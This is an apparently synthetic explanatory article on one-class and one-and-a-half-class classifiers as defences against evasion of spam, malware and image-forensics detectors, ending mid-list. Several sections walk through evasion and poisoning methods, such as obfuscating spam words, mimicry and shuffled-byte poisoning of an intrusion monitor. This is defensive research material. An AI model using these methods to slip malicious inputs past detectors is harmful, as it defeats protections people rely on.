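# One-class and one-and-a-half-class classifiers as a defence against crafted inputs

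## What is an acceptance region, and why close it?

A one-class classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from examples of a single class and treats anything unlike them as foreign. Some network intrusion monitors, for example, model normal traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. Detectors more often use a two-class classifier, which learns from labelled benign and malicious inputs and draws a boundary between them. A one-and-a-half-class classifier combines models of both kinds into a single decision. Researchers took up the one-class and one-and-a-half-class designs as a defence because a two-class detector labels every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. An attacker can therefore alter a malicious input until the detector labels it benign, even though it doesn't resemble the benign training examples.

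### Features, scores and the acceptance region

A spam filter illustrates the parts of such a detector. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) use a simple kind that is part of several real filters, including SpamAssassin. It has a fixed list of words, and for each word it records a 1 if the email contains it and a 0 if not. These numbers are the features. With a list of 1,000 words, every email becomes a row of 1,000 ones and zeros, which is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions called the feature space. Anything the features leave out, such as word order, does not affect the decision.

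The filter then computes a score:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant w₀. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter lets an email through if its score is below a threshold, here zero, and flags it otherwise. The points where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. Because the score is a weighted sum, the boundary is flat, a plane in many dimensions.

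A hypothetical spam filter scores emails by adding the weights of four words to a constant of −1: "cheap" (+3), "pills" (+2), "meeting" (−2) and "minutes" (−1). A spam email that contains "cheap" and "pills" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the filter flags it. An office email that contains "meeting" and "minutes" scores −2 − 1 − 1 = −4 and passes.

The acceptance region is the set of inputs that the detector classifies as benign and lets through. In the example, it is everything on the negative side of the boundary, whether or not anyone has sent such an email.

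The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more spam but also stops more legitimate mail. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) sums up the detector's performance in one number. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Losing a legitimate email usually does more harm than letting a spam message through, so Biggio, Fumera and Roli count only the part of the curve with a false positive rate of at most 10%, which makes their best possible value 0.1.

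### The attacker

Evasion means changing a malicious input at the time of use so that the detector accepts it. Spammers do it by misspelling telltale words and adding words common in legitimate mail. In the four-word example, writing "che@p" for "cheap" removes that feature and lowers the score from 4 to 1. Adding "meeting" lowers it to −1, so the email passes after two changes. A spammer who could only add words would fail here, because both benign words together lower the score only to 1. Such restrictions are common in practice. For example, an attacker hiding malware in a PDF file can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any.

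With no limit on the changes the attacker always wins, because she can replace the spam with a genuine business letter, which is then no longer spam. Analysts therefore give her a budget, a maximum distance between the original input and the changed one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write her problem as

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

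where x⁰ is the original malicious input, d a measure of distance and d_max the budget. The right measure depends on the application. For email it can be the number of changed words, and for images the mean squared error between the pixels of the two versions. The attacker in this formula pushes the score as low as the budget allows and does not stop once she has crossed the boundary, since a small shift of the threshold would catch an input that only just crossed.

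The best attack on the weighted-sum filter is easy to find. The attacker goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, and obfuscates those with positive weights that are present and adds those with negative weights that are missing, until the budget runs out. Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated this on 20,000 emails from a public collection, using the first 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. They compared eight filters, combining two standard ways of learning the weights (a support vector machine and logistic regression) with word lists of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Under attack, every filter eventually let through all the spam in the test set, at budgets between 30 and 50 words depending on the filter. The logistic regression filter with 20,000 words held out best at every budget, which could not have been predicted from accuracy without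 an attack, where all eight performed almost alike. The simulation somewhat favours the attacker, because it changes the rows of ones and zeros directly and doesn't require an email that still reads as a sales pitch.

It also assumes the attacker knows a lot. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the features, the model and its trained parameters, so she can compute the score of any input. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives the worst case, and a defence that survives it does not depend on secrecy. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of model, but not the trained parameters or the training data. She gathers similar data, labels it by querying the real detector if she can, trains a substitute, and attacks the substitute in the hope that the result will also pass the original. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of research on attacks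 against machine learning, equates these two attackers with what other papers call "white-box" and "gray-box" attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same two terms in its official taxonomy and adds the "black-box" attacker, who knows little or nothing about the system and can at most query it.

Poisoning tampers with the data a detector learns from, whereas evasion leaves the detector unchanged. Biggio and Roli recount an early attack in which researchers sent a spam filter spam full of ordinary words, so that after retraining it began to block legitimate mail containing those words. One-class detectors can be poisoned too. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe an intrusion monitor that learns what normal traffic looks like from the frequency of each byte value in a network packet, and keeps updating its model from live traffic. An attacker can take the packet she plans to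 use later, shuffle its bytes so that it is harmless, and send it during the learning period. Shuffling doesn't change the byte frequencies, so the monitor learns to treat the later attack as normal. Closing the acceptance region defends against evasion, but it assumes that the benign training data are clean.

### Verdicts where there are no data

Training a two-class classifier means choosing parameters that make few errors on the training examples. Parts of the feature space with no examples contribute no errors, so their labels are a by-product of fitting the boundary elsewhere. Biggio and Roli call inputs that exploit these regions "blind-spot" evasion points, and note that training can assign the regions to either class with almost no effect on training error. Most machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Biggio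 and Roli trace the problem to this assumption, which an attacker has every reason to violate.

Most of the space is also empty of training data. A list of 1,000 words allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different emails, a number with 302 digits, and the filters above learned from 10,000 emails. In the four-word example, the altered spam contains "pills" and "meeting". Perhaps no email in the training set, legitimate or not, contained both. The filter cannot detect this because it only adds up weights, so two words whose weights cancel out have the same effect on the sum whether or not they often occur together.

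Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, give an example from image forensics. A classifier is trained to tell untouched photographs from photographs smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. If it is given a cartoon or a line drawing, it still has to choose one of those two labels, and its choice will be close to random. This hardly matters in ordinary use, because people rarely submit such images. But an attacker can look for the nearest region that contains no training examples and that the classifier labels "untouched", then move a manipulated image there, often with very little visible distortion.

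For a large family of neural networks, an operator can't reliably catch inputs far from the training data by holding back low-confidence verdicts. According to *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, networks built from rectified linear units (components that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged) almost always give high-confidence predictions on such inputs. These networks are piecewise linear. Far enough out in any one direction, the network is a single linear function, and the gaps between its class scores generally keep growing, so its reported confidence rises with distance.

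Empty regions are more useful to an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector than to one who relies on a substitute model. If the label in an empty region is arbitrary, the substitute may well assign a different one, and the real detector may catch an input that passes the substitute. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore advise an attacker with limited knowledge to aim for regions where legitimate data are dense, because the substitute is more reliable there. This approach, called mimicry, makes a malicious input resemble benign ones in the features the detector measures, and it generally takes more changes to the input. An attacker with perfect knowledge can check the label at any point in an empty region and evade the detector with fewer changes.

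### Closing the region

A one-class classifier trained on benign examples draws a boundary around them and treats everything outside it as malicious, including regions with no training examples. An attacker can then no longer evade detection by moving an input into empty space. She has to bring it inside the boundary, among the benign examples or at least near them. Barni and colleagues expect this to require a larger distortion, and their expectation has a formal counterpart in the theory of classification risk.

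In this literature, an acceptance region is "closed" if it encloses the benign training data and does not extend without limit. The nearest mathematical term is "bounded". In mathematics, a set is closed if it contains its own boundary points, and the set of all points with g(x) ≤ 0 is closed in that sense even though it stretches to infinity. Where features have a fixed range, as with words that are present or absent or pixels that run from 0 to 255, no region is infinite, so closure depends on whether the region stays close to the benign examples or extends through empty space to the limits of the feature range. Closure is therefore partly a matter of degree, since a boundary can surround the benign data and still take in a lot of empty space. A tighter boundary leaves the attacker less room, but Biggio and Roli point out that it also makes the detector reject more legitimate inputs.

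Closing the region defends only against attackers who want malicious inputs accepted, which is the usual case for spam and malware. It makes the detector easier to attack for someone who wants benign inputs flagged, to make it a nuisance to its users, because almost any unusual change moves a benign input outside a closed region.

Three designs come into question:

- A one-class classifier trained on benign data accepts what resembles that data, so its acceptance region is closed.
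- A one-class classifier trained on malicious data puts its boundary around the known attacks and accepts everything else, so its acceptance region is open.
- The one-and-a-half-class classifier, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, proposed for spam and malware, runs both of these next to a two-class classifier and passes the three scores to a combiner, the last classifier in the system, which makes the decision.

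Evaluating a closed region requires measuring both how much harder evasion becomes and how much accuracy the detector loses when nobody is attacking it. One can measure the difficulty of evasion by fixing the attacker's budget and finding the detection rate that remains, or by finding how much distortion the attacker needs to get through. Some loss of accuracy is likely, because a model that learns only from untouched photographs has no information about the traces that a median filter leaves. Both measurements are necessary because a detector that flags every input is impossible to evade but useless.

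## How does a classifier learn a region from one class?

A one-class method uses benign examples to build a score that rises as an input becomes less like them, and it accepts every input whose score is below a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal result as the smallest region that contains a chosen share of normal data, say 99%. This assumes that most normal data fall in a limited region, even if they can occur anywhere. The standard bell curve, for example, extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

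The learned region is closed if, beyond some fixed distance from a benign example, the score is above the threshold in every direction. One can test this by moving in a straight line away from the example and tracking the score. If the score stays below the threshold in some direction, the region is open that way, and an attacker can move as far as she likes in that direction and stay inside it. Where features have a fixed range, the test stops at the edge of that range.

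### A Gaussian fit

The simplest method computes the mean μ of the benign examples and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Squared Mahalanobis distance is ordinary squared distance, rescaled so that a deviation counts for more in directions where benign data vary little. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but (2, 2) scores 4.2 and (2, −2) scores 80, because benign inputs rarely have one feature high and the other low. If the benign data follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of them score at most 5.99, so a classifier with that threshold accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

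The acceptance region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions, and it's closed as long as Σ has an inverse. Σ has no inverse if some feature never varies in the training data, such as a word that no benign email contains. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, ignores such directions. This leaves the region open along them, so an attacker can add those words to an email without leaving the region. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ keeps the region closed.

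A single ellipsoid also fits badly when benign data form several groups. With two well-separated clusters, the mean falls in the empty gap between them, and the method gives that point its best score.

### The smallest ball around the data

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, draw a ball around the data instead. The method, SVDD for short, looks for a centre c and a radius R that

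minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where n is the number of training examples. Each ξᵢ measures how far example i sticks out of the ball, and is zero for examples inside. This makes the margin "soft": the ball may leave out a few odd examples if that shrinks it enough. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the price. A small ν makes every example left outside expensive, so the ball grows to include nearly all of them.

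A plain ball is closed but crude. To get other shapes, SVDD first maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions and fits the ball there. It never has to compute φ, only the product of two mapped points, which a function called a kernel supplies. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

It equals 1 when x and z coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ.

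The centre of the ball turns out to be a weighted average of the mapped training points, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance from φ(x) to the centre is a constant minus 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x). An input therefore lies inside the ball exactly when the weighted sum

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

is large enough. This sum measures resemblance, so here high values mean "accept".

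### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, arrived at nearly the same classifier from another direction. Their one-class support vector machine looks for a plane that separates the mapped data from the origin, with as wide a gap as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

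It accepts x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. The vector w is again a weighted sum of mapped training points, so the rule becomes f(x) ≥ ρ. With a Gaussian kernel, the plane and the ball give the same classifier, as *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) notes in its review of kernel methods.

The parameter ν limits how many training points can fall outside the region and sets a minimum number of support vectors, the points with non-zero weight. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every training point outside the region gets this maximum weight, so there can be at most νn of them. Reaching a total of 1 takes at least νn support vectors, which lie on the boundary or outside it. With 1,000 training emails and ν = 0.05, the region leaves out at most 50 emails and has at least 50 support vectors. The limit on points outside the region applies only to the training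 data, and new benign inputs can fall outside far more often, depending on γ.

With a Gaussian kernel, the region is always bounded. The weights add up to 1, so f(x) cannot exceed the largest single kernel value, which is exp(−γd²) for an input at distance d from the nearest training point. f(x) therefore falls towards zero far from the data, while ρ is positive, so every accepted input lies within √(ln(1/ρ)/γ) of a training point.

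With a linear kernel, which leaves the inputs as they are, the one-class machine accepts everything on one side of a plane. If the benign examples cluster around (2, 2), the plane passes between them and the origin, so the machine also accepts (1000, 1000). SVDD with the same kernel still gives a closed ball. A one-class classifier therefore does not always learn a closed region, and assessing one as a detector requires knowing which kernel it uses.

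### How γ changes the region

Suppose benign inputs spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the training set happens to consist of six points at the corners of a regular hexagon: (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0), (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). By symmetry each point gets weight 1/6 for any ν below 1, and all six lie exactly on the boundary. The squared distances from one corner to all six, itself included, are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is therefore

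ρ = (1 + 2e^(−0.5) + 2e^(−1.5) + e^(−2)) / 6 = 0.466

The centre of the disc is at distance 1 from every corner, so it scores e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and the machine accepts it. The same arithmetic for other inputs and other values of γ gives:

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ρ | 0.466 | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| Centre (0, 0) | 0.607, accepted | 0.223, flagged | 0.007, flagged |
| Halfway between two corners (0.75, 0.43) | 0.499, accepted | 0.256, accepted | 0.096, flagged |
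| Next to a corner (0.95, 0) | 0.478, accepted | 0.251, accepted | 0.167, flagged |
| Far outside (3, 0) | 0.033, flagged | below 0.001, flagged | below 0.001, flagged |
| Shape of the region | one disc | a ring | six tiny islands |
| False positive rate on new benign inputs | under 1% | about 20% | over 99.9% |

At γ = 0.5 the region is almost exactly the disc through the six points. A hole opens in the middle at about γ = 1.35, and the ring breaks into islands just above γ = 2. At γ = 5 each island is about 0.013 across, so the machine accepts little more than copies of its training examples.

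The training error cannot show this, since no training point lies outside the region in any of the three cases and the error is always zero. More training points would fill the gaps and allow a larger γ, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even large samples leave wide gaps.

A small γ isn't always right. If benign inputs lay only on a ring, the disc at γ = 0.5 would let an attacker use any point inside the ring, and γ = 1.5 would be the better choice. Six points are too few to show whether benign inputs fill the disc or lie only on the ring.

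### Deep versions

Kernel methods become slow on large datasets because the computation they need grows at least with the square of the number of examples. They also depend on someone choosing good features. In *One-Class Classification*, a survey of methods for images, Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) found that most methods since 2017 use features from deep neural networks. Some feed these features to a classical one-class method, and others train the features and the classifier together.

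Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced, belongs to the second group. It replaces the fixed map φ with a neural network with weights W, and in its simpler form trains the network to

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖²

plus a penalty on large weights. The network learns to send benign examples close to the centre c, and an input's score is its squared distance from c after passing through the network. A second form includes the radius and ν, as in the original SVDD.

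A network that sends every input to c has zero error on this objective, but it is useless because it accepts everything. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and show that certain designs permit it. If the centre can move during training, training can set all the weights to zero and the centre to the resulting constant output. If the layers have bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), the network can learn to output c for every input. The authors therefore fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained network on some of the data, and leave out bias terms.

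Even if the network avoids collapse, the region it accepts may not be closed in input space. The ball is closed in the network's output space, but the objective doesn't prevent the network from mapping inputs far from the training data into it.

Autoencoders are the more common deep method. An encoder compresses the input to a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The autoencoder trains on benign data alone, and an input's score is its reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and its rebuilt version. Designers hope the network learns only what benign inputs have in common, and so rebuilds anything else poorly. This depends heavily on the amount of compression, because with none, the autoencoder could copy every input perfectly and would accept everything.

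*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies well even with strong compression. Suppose benign points lie close to the diagonal in the plane, and a linear autoencoder compresses each point to the average m of its two coordinates and rebuilds it as (m, m). It rebuilds the benign point (1, 1.2) as (1.1, 1.1), with a mean squared error of 0.01, but it rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, with an error of zero. The detector therefore rates an input far from all training data as more normal than a benign example.

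Bouman and Heskes prove this for any number of dimensions. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects inputs onto a flat subspace, the same one that principal component analysis (PCA) would find, and leaves every point already in that subspace unchanged. The subspace extends without limit, so the acceptance region is an infinite slab around it.

Networks of rectified linear units can behave much the same way, since they too become linear far enough from the training data. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and found near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. When trained on two separate clusters, however, the sigmoid networks reconstructed a strip between the clusters better than many of the training points.

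The authors also found the problem in images. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers, and then searched the plane of possible codes for images with a low reconstruction error. One such image resembles none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. The effect didn't appear in every run; it depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. The experiment shows that a low error on benign data is no evidence that the region is closed, but it doesn't show how often a typical autoencoder has such gaps.

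### Setting the threshold without malicious examples

The operator of a one-class detector can set its threshold with benign data alone. She keeps some benign examples out of training, scores them by how much they differ from the training data, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share would be flagged. With 1,000 held-out emails and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the scores of the ten emails least like the training data. Ten emails give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%.

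The examples must be ones the model hasn't trained on. In the hexagon example with γ = 5, the false positive rate is zero when measured on the training points but close to 100% on held-out points. The operator could then lower the threshold until the islands grew to a useful size, or start again with a smaller γ.

How tight the region should be depends on whether missed anomalies or false alarms do more harm. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues recommend a tighter region where a missed anomaly does serious harm, as in fraud detection, and a looser one where a system checks so many inputs that its operators couldn't handle the false alarms. A tighter region also helps if a few malicious examples are in the training data, since it tends to exclude them. If benign inputs change over time, the false positive rate moves away from its target and the operator has to set the threshold again.

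Many publications on unsupervised detection set their thresholds with labelled data, and few methods do without it, according to *DQS* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection in time series. *D2H-AD* (2026), for example, mentions cutoffs based on percentiles but takes its main threshold from the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, which requires labelled anomalies. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) also used labels to choose the detectors' settings, and acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are therefore not truly unsupervised. Accuracy figures obtained this way are likely to be better than an operator with only benign data can expect.

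### Choosing between models

An operator can use benign data to set the false positive rate, but not to estimate the detection rate. This makes it hard to choose settings such as γ and the amount of compression in an autoencoder, or even the type of model. If the operator gives every candidate a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the candidates all look equally good. They differ in how much of the remaining space they accept, but the operator cannot measure this with held-out benign examples.

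One approach is to prefer the candidate model with the smallest region. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, generate artificial outliers spread evenly through the space. The share of these outliers that a model accepts estimates the size of its region, so one can choose settings that keep this share low without flagging too many benign examples. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, go further by training a two-class classifier to separate the real data from artificial points.

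Estimating a region's size from random points works well in a few dimensions and badly in many. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, so its size is easy to estimate from random points in the square. In 20 dimensions, a ball fills about one forty-millionth of the cube around it. A million random points in the cube would probably all miss the ball, so they couldn't distinguish it from a ball with half its radius. Drawing the points from closer to the data helps, but someone has to decide how close.

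Evenly spread outliers are also a poor model of an attacker. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues point out that the one-class support vector machine already implicitly assumes that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. That is a reasonable default for faults in a machine that nobody has seen fail. But an attacker who can compute the score will look for the accepted input nearest to her own, so a small gap near that input is more useful to her than a large one far away. Bouman and Heskes suggest a check that is closer to this kind of attack and needs no malicious examples. An optimisation procedure searches for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well but that lie far from the benign data. Finding such an input proves that the region has a gap, though a failed search is only weak evidence that there is none, since a better search might still find one.

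## Does a closed region force an attacker to change the input more?

Closing a detector's acceptance region while keeping its false positive rate the same makes evasion harder from some starting points and easier from others. A malicious input far from all benign data usually needs a larger change to be accepted than it would against a two-class classifier. An input that differs from benign data only in the way known attacks do may need a smaller change.

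### The risk that an attack adds

Biggio and Corona based the case for their one-and-a-half-class design on classification risk, the average loss per input. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk R(f) of a detector f is its probability of error. Let a(x) be the input that arrives in place of x once attacks begin, y its true class and ℓ the loss. The attack then changes the risk by

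R_attack(f) − R_before(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(a(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x))]

Senders of benign inputs don't alter them, so a(x) = x for the benign class and the two terms cancel. Only the malicious class contributes. If π is the share of inputs that are malicious, the difference is

π × (share of malicious inputs accepted under attack − share accepted before)

Suppose the detector accepts some region B. Flagging B instead would raise the error rate by (1 − π) times the share of benign inputs in B and lower it by π times the share of malicious inputs in B, where π is the proportion of all inputs that are malicious. If B is almost empty before an attack, both amounts are close to zero. During an attack, the reduction can be large while the increase stays the same. For example, if half of all email is spam and B contains 0.1% of legitimate email but 30% of the altered spam, flagging B adds 0.05 percentage points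 to the error rate and removes 15.

This argument's weakness is that it assumes the attack stays the same. Once the designer flags B, the attacker will look for another accepted region, and the 15-point gain will last only if she cannot reach one within her budget.

Shrinking the region of accepted inputs never helps an attacker, because the original region already accepted every input that the smaller one accepts. But a designer who trains a one-class classifier draws a new boundary instead of shrinking the existing region. If he holds the false positive rate constant, the new region can extend past the old one in places.

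### A half-plane and a disc

A constructed example with two features shows the effect. For benign inputs, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Known malicious inputs lie around (4, 0). Two detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%.

The first classifier accepts every input with x₁ up to 2.33. An ideal two-class classifier would learn this half-plane if malicious inputs had the same bell-shaped spread around (4, 0) as benign ones have around (0, 0). The second accepts every input inside a disc around the origin, as a Gaussian fit to the benign data would. The share of benign inputs outside a disc of radius R is e^(−R²/2), which equals 1% at R = √(2 ln 100) = 3.03.

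From the typical malicious point (4, 0), the attacker has to move 4 − 2.33 = 1.67 to enter the half-plane but only 4 − 3.03 = 0.97 to enter the disc, so the closed region is easier to evade from there. From the unusual point (4, 6), she still has to move only 1.67 to enter the half-plane, since she can leave x₂ unchanged and go to (2.33, 6), where there is practically no benign data. But (4, 6) is 7.21 from the origin, so she has to move 7.21 − 3.03 = 4.18 to enter the disc.

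The half-plane's false positives are all on the side where the known attacks are, while the disc's are in every direction, including around (−4, 0), where nobody has seen an attack. The disc's boundary must therefore lie further out on the malicious side to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. Among malicious inputs with x₁ = 4, the disc requires a larger change than the half-plane only if x₂ is above 2.48 or below −2.48. If x₂ varies among malicious inputs as it does among benign ones, that is about 1.3% of them. The closed region compares even less well when there are more features. With six independent features of this kind, the ball that contains 99% of benign inputs has a radius of 4.10, so it accepts a malicious input at distance 4 from the centre without any change.

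However, straight-line distance doesn't capture one advantage of a closed region. Biggio and colleagues argue that a tight boundary forces the attacker to imitate benign inputs, which may be impossible because a malicious network packet or PDF file has to contain a working exploit. Suppose the exploit in the example works only if x₂ is at least 4. The attacker at (4, 6) can still enter the half-plane by moving 1.67, but she can't enter the disc without breaking the exploit, because no point in the disc has x₂ above 3.03.

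Attackers may also be able to imitate legitimate samples, but at a high cost. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) discusses spammers who began sending their text as images in 2006 to get past text filters. Researchers responded with classifiers that used visual features to tell spam images from legitimate ones. To imitate legitimate images in those features, spammers would have had to add colours and elements, which would have made each file larger and more expensive to send. Counting the changed features does not measure that expense.

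### Volume is a poor guide to distance

Research on open-set recognition studies classifiers that will meet classes missing from their training data, such as a dog recogniser that someone shows a raccoon. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a measure of how much empty space such a classifier accepts, the open-space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

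Here f(x) is 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for others, S is a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and O is the open space, the part of S far from all of them. The ratio is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines "far" as more than a fixed radius from every positive training example.

Suppose S in the example has a radius of 100 and everything outside the disc counts as open. The half-plane then has an open-space risk of 99.8% and the disc a risk of zero, but the disc is easier to enter from (4, 0). Like a test with evenly spread outliers, the measure weights all open space equally, however near it is to the attacker's input. Scheirer and colleagues justify the equal weights by the principle of indifference, arguing that far from known data there is no reason to think one label more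 likely than another.

Bounded risk alone is even weaker evidence of security. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that the risk can always be bounded for a deep network with bounded inputs and bounded activation functions. All of the network's outputs lie in some box, so a classifier can bound the risk just by treating anything outside the box as unknown. That box can be far larger than the area that benign inputs occupy.

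Bendale and Boult show that a classifier can reach zero open-space risk by adding up scores that fall with distance from the training examples and accepting only totals above a threshold. The one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel has a score of this form. They warn that at the threshold where the risk reaches zero, the classifier may accept hardly anything beyond its training examples. They also point out that rejecting inputs close to a linear support vector machine's plane does not control the risk, because most of the empty space the machine accepts lies far from the plane.

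A two-class classifier can have a closed region too. The score of a two-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant, and far from all training data only the constant remains. The acceptance region is closed if that constant gives a "malicious" verdict; otherwise, the classifier accepts everything far away. Ordinary training doesn't aim for either outcome.

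### Requiring an input to pass both

The half-plane is weak against unusual inputs and the disc against typical ones, so a designer can accept only inputs that lie in both. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of a region A. For any two regions A and B that overlap,

d(x, A ∩ B) ≥ max(d(x, A), d(x, B))

Every point in the overlap belongs to A, so none can be nearer to x than the nearest point of A, and the same is true for B. The inequality holds for any measure of distance and any shape of region.

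The overlap of the half-plane and the disc is 1.67 away from (4, 0) and 4.18 away from (4, 6). Each of these equals the larger of the point's distances to the half-plane and to the disc. The overlap can also be further away than either shape. From (4, 3), the half-plane is 1.67 away and the disc is 1.97 away, but the nearest point of each lies outside the other, so the attacker has to move 1.98 to reach a point in both.

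The price is a higher false positive rate. A benign input now fails if it lies outside either region, so two detectors with a rate of 1% each can have up to 2% together. Here it is about 1.75%, because some benign inputs lie outside both. A designer who can afford only 1% has to loosen both regions. The table compares several choices:

| Accepted inputs | False positive rate | Distance from (4, 0) | Distance from (4, 6) |
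|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane, x₁ up to 2.33 | 1% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Disc, radius 3.03 | 1% | 0.97 | 4.18 |
| Both of these | about 1.75% | 1.67 | 4.18 |
| Half-plane up to 2.58 and disc of radius 3.26 | under 1% | 1.42 | 3.96 |
| Half-plane up to 2.33 and disc of radius 5 | just over 1% | 1.67 | 2.30 |

The last row is the case the risk argument describes. A disc of radius 5 leaves out about four benign inputs in a million, so adding it to the half-plane barely raises the false positive rate and does not weaken the detector anywhere. It also helps less, raising the distance from (4, 6) only from 1.67 to 2.30. The detector in the row above requires almost as large a change from each starting point as the better of the two original detectors, and its false positive rate is no higher than either of theirs.

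*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) suggests filtering spam in two stages. A two-class filter catches spam that resembles earlier spam, and a one-class classifier trained on legitimate email checks whatever the first filter lets through. The user decides how much spam of a new kind may get past the second stage, say one message in a hundred, and the designer looks for the rule that stops the fewest legitimate messages within that limit. Designers usually fix the false positive rate instead and try to detect as much as possible. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, under mild conditions and with matching limits, the two problems have the same solutions.

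### When flagging rare inputs is the best rule

Most one-class methods flag the inputs that are rarest among benign data. In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006), El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification for this in the literature, and they treated detection as a game between a learner and an adversary.

The learner knows the distribution P of benign inputs exactly. This sets aside the problem of learning from a limited sample, so the error that remains is a lower limit on the error of any real detector. The learner chooses a function r that gives the probability of flagging each possible input. The false positive rate, which is the average of r over P, may not exceed a limit δ. The adversary knows P and r and chooses a distribution Q of malicious inputs from a permitted set. The detection rate is the average of r over Q, and the learner wants the r that makes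 this rate highest against the worst Q the adversary can choose. A "hard" rule flags a given input either always or never, while a "soft" rule may flag it some of the time.

Flagging the rarest inputs is not always best, even among hard rules. Take three possible inputs with benign probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85%, and a false positive limit of 10%. The learner can flag the first or the second, but not both. If the adversary can only send them with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 97%, flagging the second catches 2% of her inputs, while flagging the rarer first one catches only 1%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson think this matters in practice, because an intruder who has watched legitimate users will probably copy their most common behaviour, and her inputs may be even more concentrated there than theirs.

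They prove that flagging the rarest inputs is the best hard rule if the adversary has enough freedom, in two respects:

- If she can favour a common input over a rarer one, she must also be able to shift probability between the two so that, over both strategies together, the rarer one gets at least as much.
- If two inputs are equally common among benign data, she must be able to swap their probabilities.

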